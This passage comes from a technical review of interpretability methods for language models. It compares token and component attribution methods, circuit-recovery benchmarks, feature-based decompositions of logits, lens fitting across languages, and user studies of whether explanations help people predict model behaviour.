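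LTP leads on all three sets. AttnLRP would probably do well here too, since LTP's default rules for assigning credit match its own. The same approach therefore does best on Llama models in two quite different tests, one based on grammar and one on removal. The results on GPT-2 don't conflict either. LTP came first for prompt tokens, but Jantsch and colleagues did not include ALTI-Logit or LRP, the two methods that beat AttnLRP in the grammar test.

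The ranking changes in other models, although the paper says it holds there. In Qwen3-4B, DePass leads on Known 1000 with 20.5, ahead of LTP with 15.8. In Llama-2-7B, mean attention leads on IMDb with 31.9 against 26.3. All the results come from a single run, so it is hard to know which of the smaller gaps are real.

IMDb is also a weak test for Llama-3.1-8B. With a random order, the disruption test left 84% of the probability on average. A review usually contains many signs of its verdict, and the model has only two labels to choose from. DePass did worse than the random order there, so the words it ranked highest were less useful than the ones it ranked lowest.

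DePass did much better in its developers' own tests. Using Llama-2-13B, Hong and colleagues found that removing the tokens DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the answer substantially more than removing those ranked highest by attention or gradient methods, on both Known 1000 and the "John and Mary" task. All the methods did about equally well in the recovery test, which Hong and colleagues attribute to most methods finding the few tokens the prediction needs. But when Jantsch and colleagues tested DePass on the same data with Llama-2-7B, its disruption score was worse than that of either kind of attention. The models differ, but the way tokens were removed may well explain part of the reversal. Hong and colleagues assembled the remaining tokens into a new prompt, while Jantsch and colleagues replaced the removed tokens with zeros.

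The good results for attention point to another gap in these tests. The attention weights at the last position are the same whether we want to explain "Paris" or "Rome", so they can show which words the model used but not which token those words made more likely. A disruption test that tracks only the correct answer can't detect this limitation, but one that tracks the logit difference between two candidates, as Arras and colleagues did, could.

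### Ranking heads and neurons

Jantsch and colleagues ran similar tests on components, ranking all the attention heads and MLP neurons, then removing or restoring them in that order. They compared LTP with plain gradients, attribution patching and simple rankings by size, but did not test DLA.

| Ranking | Llama-3.1-8B, facts | Llama-3.1-8B, "John and Mary" | GPT-2 Large, facts | GPT-2 Large, "John and Mary" |
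|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.8 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Plain gradient | 27.3 | 31.0 | −74.3 | −22.2 |
| Size of head activations | 92.8 | 92.9 | 60.4 | 75.3 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 | 230.7 | 142.0 |
| LTP | 123.5 | 86.9 | 191.1 | 112.3 |

LTP does best on one of these four tasks, attribution patching on two, and the size of a head's activations on one. Ranking heads by activation size takes no account of which token the model predicts, yet it beat attribution patching on both Llama tasks. This suggests that a method can score well partly by keeping the model functioning normally, since restoring the heads with the largest activations first soon gives the later layers something close to their normal input.

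In the disruption half of the test on Llama, removing the top-ranked components left less than 1% of the probability on average for every method except random ranking, so nearly all of the differences between methods come from the recovery half. There, leaving out components that suppress the answer can push scores above 100. A method can therefore score above 200 overall by finding a set of components that behaves quite differently from the original model.

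Zeroing components also creates unusual states, so Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP with activation patching as well. They scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B with both methods on 200 "John and Mary" prompts. The correlation was 0.80, and the two top-20 lists shared 70% of their heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, which they attribute to the roughly 900 heads that have almost no effect and are ordered mostly by noise. This comparison is better evidence for LTP than the removal scores, but they didn't report it for the other methods.

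### Recovering a circuit

Circuit tests, like the one that Edin and colleagues used for GIM, usually fill the gaps with activations from a contrasting prompt instead of zeros. Let $m$ be the logit difference, $C_k$ the model with only the top-ranked share $k$ of its connections intact, and $C_0$ the model with none intact. The share of the behaviour that the circuit recovers is

$$F_k=\frac{m(C_k)-m(C_0)}{m(\text{full model})-m(C_0)}.$$

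*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which summarises this curve with two measures. The first is the average of $F_k$ over circuit sizes, where higher is better. The second is the average distance between $F_k$ and 1, where lower is better. A circuit that produces 1.4 times the full model's logit difference scores better than an exact match on the first measure, but has an error of 0.4 on the second. The second measure is closer to what most people mean by faithfulness.

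Mueller and colleagues compared methods for locating circuits across the benchmark's four tasks and five models. They found that attribution methods, such as attribution patching, and methods that learn which parts of the model to keep did best. Later work has refined both.

Researchers usually reduce saturation errors in attribution patching by averaging the gradient over a path between the contrasting prompt and the original (*Beyond Patching*, 2026). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested an alternative called RelP, which applies LRP-style rules in the backward pass. On MIB's Llama 3.1 tasks, RelP worked well for scoring connections between heads and MLPs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a competition on MIB, combining several methods worked particularly well, as did discarding components whose contributions were unstable.

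The largest recent gain comes from learning the scores. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns a ranking of the model's parts by training with the lower-ranked ones masked out. It beat the runner-up by 46% to 343%, depending on the model and task. A lead is unsurprising because the training is so close to the test. The result shows that rankings can be better than those gradients provide, but a learned ranking doesn't divide a logit into contributions.

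Results on MIB also apply only to parts of the size it tests. The original benchmark ranks whole heads and MLPs, or the connections between them. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cites attribution patching's near-best performance on MIB as a reason to use it on individual neurons, which is a large extrapolation. *Matryoshka attribution* addresses this by extending the benchmark to neurons and single token positions, and by retuning the gradient baselines instead of copying their old scores.

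Results also depend on the choice of prompts and measure. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* warns that circuit results are sensitive to the contrasting inputs. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) first checks that its measure tracks the behaviour it wants to explain, which is sensible because a method can only find the circuit for whatever the measure captures.

### Keeping the same amount of text

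Some tests of prompt words use the scores themselves, not just their order. In one, researchers keep each word's embedding with a probability equal to the word's score, then measure how close the next-token distribution stays to the original. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method does better on this test if it gives high scores to many words, whether or not they are the right ones, because more of the text is kept. The table shows this effect on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B.

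| Method | Words kept on average | Score for keeping the important words |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

Random scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing a word's value vectors, came last when the test kept only eight words.

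Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to whatever power makes their average equal a fixed target. If three words have scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, half of them remain on average. Squaring the scores gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04, so about a third remain. They then compare the methods at the same average, for targets from 5% to 95%.

With this control, random scores fell to last place in the test that keeps the important words, as they should. But no method was clearly best on both Llama and Mistral, and most beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. In the test that removes the important words, random scores still beat at least two established methods on each model.

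Grad-ELLM came first on average in that removal test, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. On one of the models, its lead comes from a single set of yes/no questions, where the scores are several times larger than elsewhere. Without that set, it would rank behind attention, Value Zeroing and DeepLIFT (a method related to gradient × input) on that model. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses based on its results for each model and data set, an advantage the other methods did not have.

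The ranking changed again when the attention weights were held at their original values, so that removing a word could not change where the heads attend. Grad-ELLM then fell to seventh out of nine on one model and stayed first on the other. Methods such as LRP and DePass also treat attention as fixed, so a test that lets attention change partly measures an effect they leave out by design.

### Deleting words or replacing them

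Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested how much the verdict depends on what happens to the unimportant words. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples, filtering out tokens that might reveal the label. They measured how much of the model's score for its answer survived:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{s(\text{altered text})-s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text})-s(\text{empty text})}.$$

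In one example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. When only "gorgeous" and "seductive" are kept, the score is 0.72 if the other words are deleted and 0.61 if random words replace them. The two words therefore retain 79% of the increase over the empty text with deletion, and 39% with replacement.

To judge such numbers, Basu and Chakraborty compared each explanation with 50 random selections of the same size. The share it beat, its "win rate", should be about 50% for an uninformative method. They tested attention and gradient scores in seven models of up to 8 billion parameters, on four English data sets.

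In 5 of 28 cases, switching from deletion to replacement moved attention's win rate across 55%, the threshold for positive evidence. The largest change was in Llama-3.2-3B on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. With deletion, attention won 86.4% of the time, slightly more than gradients at 83.7%. With replacement, attention won only 42.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while gradients stayed almost the same at 83.4%.

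Explanations sometimes did worse with deletion than with replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's attention scores won 71.3% of the time with deletion and 91.8% with replacement, perhaps because deleting most of a long review leaves a very strange text. Results also depended on the wording of the instructions. On short reviews, the win rate for attention in GPT-2 fell from 72.7% to 43.4% when a minimal prompt replaced the standard one.

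With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, data set and method had a win rate below 50%, and most of these used gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 "anti-faithful", which is too strong for values such as 49.6%. But some were far below chance, such as 29.5% for gradients in GPT-2 on the sentence-pair task. In these cases, the gradient often ranked opening function words such as "a" above the words that carried the meaning.

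They also compared the selected tokens with the ones people had marked as evidence. Across three models, the overlap with human choices had no detectable correlation with the win rate. This is a reason not to use human judgement as the known evidence. The concern applies less directly to subject-verb agreement, where grammar determines the right answer, but a model might not follow the grammar either.

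Replacing words at random still produces odd sentences. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, propose averaging over everything that could have stood in a word's place. If $q_j(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $j$ given the rest of the prompt, the word's score is

$$A_j=\log\frac{p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})}{\sum_v q_j(v)\,p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt with }v\text{ at }j)}.$$

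Suppose that only "key" and "keys" fit in "The … to the cabinets", that they are equally likely, and that the model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 with "key" and 0.2 with "keys". The average is 0.5, so the score of "key" is $\log 1.6$, or 0.47. Unlikely replacements get little weight, which keeps the altered prompts realistic. Computing the exact sum requires a separate calculation for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Shilpika and colleagues tried the method on seven prompts, far too few to rank other methods against it.

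*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* replaces a removed word with a mask token, which gives the model a kind of input it saw in training, but only if it was trained with that token.

### Comparisons still missing

No single test has yet compared all the strongest methods for attributing predictions to prompt words. Arras and colleagues left out DePass and integrated gradients, and their work predates LTP. Jantsch and colleagues left out ALTI-Logit, LRP and AttnLRP. Running all these methods on the same Llama and GPT-2 models, with both deletion and replacement, would show whether ALTI-Logit's lead on GPT-2 extends beyond grammar.

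The tests on components leave out DLA, which would be easy to add because ranking heads and neurons by DLA takes one forward pass. It would probably do poorly at recovery, as it did in Oskin's search for small sets of components that reproduce a prediction. It might do much better in a test limited to the last few layers.

Lenses are harder to include in these tests because they give one reading per layer instead of a score for each head. Researchers could take the change in the reading across a layer, that layer's DLA and its gradient × activation, then remove the layer and see which number was closest to the effect of removing it. Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses, but their results don't show how a lens would rank components.

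Existing error figures can't be used to rank the methods because they measure error against different effects. Baroni and colleagues measured the error of direct logit attribution against direct effects, while Zhang and Wang measured the error of attribution patching against total effects. A fair comparison would use the same prompts, target and replacement values for every method and report direct and total effects separately.

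## Do these readings make a prediction understandable to people?

An attribution can pass every test of faithfulness and still not help a reader understand the prediction. A list of DLA scores for Qwen3-4B's 1,152 attention heads would give each head's exact contribution, but few readers could tell from it why the model chose one label over another. Words are easier to read than scores, but if a lens shows "London" partway through a model, the word may reflect the lens as much as the model.

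### Splitting an unembedding row into features

DLA divides a token's score among components but treats the token's unembedding row as a single direction, although one row may have to represent several meanings. For example, the word "bug" has the same row in a text about insects and a text about software. Sparse Readout Prism (SRP), which He and colleagues introduced in 2026, splits the rows themselves.

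SRP uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each row from a few entries in a large dictionary. The dictionary for Qwen3.5-2B has 65,536 entries, called features, and each row can use at most 256 of them. With $\bar u$ for the average row, $g_k$ for the direction of feature $k$, $\theta_{t,k}$ for the amount of it in token $t$'s row, and $\eta_t$ for whatever the features miss, each row becomes

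$$u_t=\bar u+\sum_k\theta_{t,k}\,g_k+\eta_t.$$

If $h$ is the normalised state, the difference between the logits of tokens $A$ and $B$ is then

$$z_A-z_B=\sum_k(\theta_{A,k}-\theta_{B,k})\,(g_k\cdot h)+(\eta_A-\eta_B)\cdot h.$$

The average row cancels in the difference between two tokens' logits. A feature contributes a lot to that difference if its weight is much larger in one token's row than in the other's and the state has a large component along the feature.

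Suppose the row for "bug" contains 2 units of a "defect" feature and 1.5 of an "insect" feature, and the row for "insect" contains only 2 units of the "insect" feature. In a software text, the state might measure 3 along "defect" and 0.5 along "insect". The "defect" feature then adds 6 to the lead of "bug" over "insect", and the "insect" feature subtracts 0.25. In a text about a garden, the logit of "bug" could be just as high, but most of it would come from the "insect" feature.

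The main example from He and colleagues is the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". Qwen3.5-2B puts "bug" ahead of "insect" by 20.37 logits. The features' contributions add up to 20.43, which leaves −0.06 unexplained. The features that contribute most concern software faults, with top tokens such as "defect", "crash" and "debug". After "The child watched a tiny crawling", features for mosquitoes, bees and beetles help put "bug" ahead of "error". A simpler method would be to list the tokens whose rows lie closest to the difference between the two candidates' rows, but for "bug" and "insect" that list is mostly spelling variants such as "Bug", "bugs" and "BUG".

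### How much the features capture

He and colleagues counted a logit difference as covered if the features alone gave the right sign and an error of less than half the size of the difference. SRP covered between 71.6% and 81.2% of the differences in each of six models, 8.9 to 17.3 percentage points more than the best simpler method. The average error was about 0.7 logits whether the two tokens were close or far apart. Coverage was therefore only 23% for the closest pairs, which are often the ones people want explained, and rose to 97% for the pairs furthest apart.

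They also tested whether the features separate the senses of ambiguous words. For each sense, they chose the eight features that best distinguished it in a set of training sentences, then assigned each new sentence to the sense whose eight features contributed most. This gave the right sense 90% of the time in Qwen3.5-2B, 92% in Qwen3.5-9B and 80% in a distilled Llama model, compared with about 41% when they shuffled the training labels. A simple classifier on the full state did better, at 92% to 97%, so SRP adds no information that wasn't already in the state. The test used the features' numbers, not their descriptions, so it shows that the features track meaning but not that a person could work out the meaning by reading the descriptions.

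SRP can also be combined with DLA to show which layer wrote a contribution and which feature it went through. On the prompt "The source has not been checked yet. The appropriate next action is to", Qwen3.5-2B's logit for "verify" is 4.31 higher than its logit for "assume". The final layer looks like a minor contributor under DLA, which attributes only 0.7 logits of this difference to it, because large contributions within the layer cancel. Features for verifying and checking contribute 3.5 logits, and other features, including some for "assume" and similar verbs, offset most of that.

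The 0.7 follows from the model's weights and the recorded scale, while the 3.5 also depends on the dictionary. He et al. point out that two dictionaries can rebuild the same score but divide it differently among their features. When they retrained the dictionary for Qwen3.5-2B from a new random start, it recovered 72–75% of the tokens that two other versions had agreed on for the same comparison. The features also overlap. Removing one feature's direction from the state changed the score by about a third more than the feature's stated contribution.

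### One state, two languages

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens must both be fitted to a corpus. To test how much the choice of corpus matters, He and colleagues fitted Jacobian lenses to English and to Chinese web text and applied them to the same states from 80 prompts. The table shows how often two lenses gave different top tokens in Ministral-3-8B.

| Lenses compared | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
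|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Two English lenses | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Two Chinese lenses | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

The comparisons within a language show that the choice of texts hardly matters, so the disagreement in the first row comes from the language. In Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51–80% of prompts, and tripling the number of texts made little difference. English and German lenses disagreed about as often in the earlier layers tested.

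One example uses a Chinese prompt for the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English lens gives "London" and the Chinese lens gives "伦敦", the Chinese name for the city, even though both are applied to the same numbers. This is probably because, in the Chinese fitting texts, a state that represents London mostly promotes the Chinese name.

This undermines a popular kind of evidence about which language a model "thinks" in. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found English words in the Jacobian lens's middle-layer readings on a Chinese prompt and took them as a sign that the intermediate computation happens in English. But on 39 of He and colleagues' 80 prompts, the English lens gave mostly Latin script across the layers and the Chinese lens gave mostly Chinese characters, so someone with only one of these lenses could have drawn either conclusion.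 The lenses split this way less often when they were fitted on more texts. The plain logit lens has no fitting corpus, so this objection doesn't apply to it, but it has its own bias towards certain tokens. Showing that a model works in English would require at least English readings from lenses fitted to several languages.

The English and Chinese lenses often share a dominant feature even when their top tokens differ. In the London case, the same SRP feature dominates both scores. Across all cases where the top tokens differed, the dominant feature was the same 44% of the time in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral. Saying that a state represents London is therefore safer than saying that it represents London in English. Even the safer claim needs checking, because in Qwen the dominant features also differed in most of these cases.

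### Can people predict the model better?

One way to test understanding is to ask people what a model will do, with and without an explanation. Yin and Neubig did this for GPT-2 in 2022. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which one the model preferred. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the prompt with its influential words highlighted, either for the model's choice alone or for that choice over the alternative. The model's choice was correct in half of the examples, so participants couldn't succeed just by picking the correct word. The table shows how often they guessed correctly, over 4,000 guesses.

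| Explanation | All examples | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% |
| Erasing words | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% |
| Contrastive erasing | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% |

Contrastive explanations were the most helpful, but the gain over no explanation was only three or four percentage points. When the model was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most valuable, participants did little better than chance.

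Other early studies were more discouraging. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested people on examples other than the ones explained, so an explanation couldn't give away the answer. A combined explanation that users rated among the best did not clearly improve their predictions of the model's output. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit the text and watch the model's prediction and its explanation change. When they later predicted the model's output, they did barely better than guessing and no better than people without explanations, even for simple linear models.

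Explanations can make people more confident in their predictions without making those predictions much more accurate. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave 28 people GPT-4's explanations of its own answers. Their average confidence in predicting its next answers rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. These explanations were fluent prose, not attributions, but a clear list of words could easily have the same effect.

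A second study, Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), used a language model, GPT-5-mini, in place of people. GPT-5-mini read a passage, a question and another model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to a second question about the passage. The attributions came from a method that alters parts of the input and measures the change in the output. A fixed template turned each one into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

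| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| The model's explanation after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| The model's reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

A single token did not help people, although most attribution methods for prompts score individual tokens. Adding up the scores within each sentence might therefore make them more useful, at least for questions about a passage.

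But predictions can improve without insight into the particular model. Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers, by 18.2 points on average, so it seems to help mostly by giving information about the passage and the question. The sentences could help in the same way. It is also unclear whether people would benefit as GPT-5-mini did. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model doing the same task as the human participants matched their yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time.

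In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested the logit lens with beginners, first teaching it to 13 philosophy graduate students. Nine of the ten who finished the exercise found something potentially interesting in their own prompts, but they struggled to generalize from it. One was unsure how to "draw firm conclusions about general trends".

Lincroft and colleagues then built a browser tool that combines the lens with activation patching, and compared it with Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of how GPT-2 works. They tested 61 people without AI training. Those who used the new tool answered 7.4 of 13 questions correctly on average, and those who used Transformer Explainer answered 8.7, a difference that could be due to chance. Users of the new tool rated their understanding above their measured score on six of nine topics, compared with one of nine for the other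 group, although ratings and scores are hard to compare. The questions were about how language models generate text in general, so the study didn't test whether the lens helped anyone understand a particular prediction. None of these studies gave people a chart of component contributions.

### Obstacles to reading the output

Concepts that take more than one token are one obstacle. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Llama-3.1-8B has to work out that a description refers to a black hole before it can answer "event horizon". The Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth, but that token would fit "black coffee" just as well. The paper's remedy, Concept Lens, has the model complete such fragments using the prompt as context, then scores each completed phrase against the original state. Across five models and 2,400 prompts, the right phrase reached the top ten 37% of the time with the Jacobian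 lens and 55% with the newer R-Lens, compared with 22% for an older method that relies on a fixed list of phrases. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates themselves, the rate was 80–99%, so the main difficulty is generating the phrase. They also caution that a model may not represent the intermediate concept that a question seems to require.

Negative contributions are easy to misread. In one example, He and colleagues prompt Qwen3.5-2B to summarise an email and ignore an instruction inside it to delete files. They explain the logit of "summarize" minus the logit of "delete", which is −4.0. The largest contribution, −2.9, comes from a feature whose top tokens are "deleting", "deletes" and "deleted". The contribution is negative because the feature supports "delete", which has the higher logit, but a reader might think the negative score means the model rejected deletion.

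Even if people can read each contribution, there may be too many to take in. In Qwen3.5-2B, it typically takes 76 features to account for 80% of the contributions to a score, counting positive and negative contributions by absolute size. The two charts for "bug" by He and colleagues label only eleven features in total. Such a chart is a fair summary if the omitted features are unrelated to one another, but a reader can't check that from the chart.

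Finally, the top tokens may have nothing recognisable in common. After the word "Monday", the logit lens on Ministral-3-8B gives the fragment "Krie" as the top token in most of the middle layers. It does the same after "The" at the start of a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, so the reading probably reflects the first position in the text rather than the meaning of either word. SRP's features can have this problem too, such as one in the "bug" charts whose top tokens are single capital letters. When one of the researchers checked 99 feature labels in their charts, 85 described a more or less recognisable group of words, but only 66 were relevant to the prediction and pushed it in the expected direction. The researchers had chosen these charts as illustrations, so an ordinary prediction may well be harder to read.
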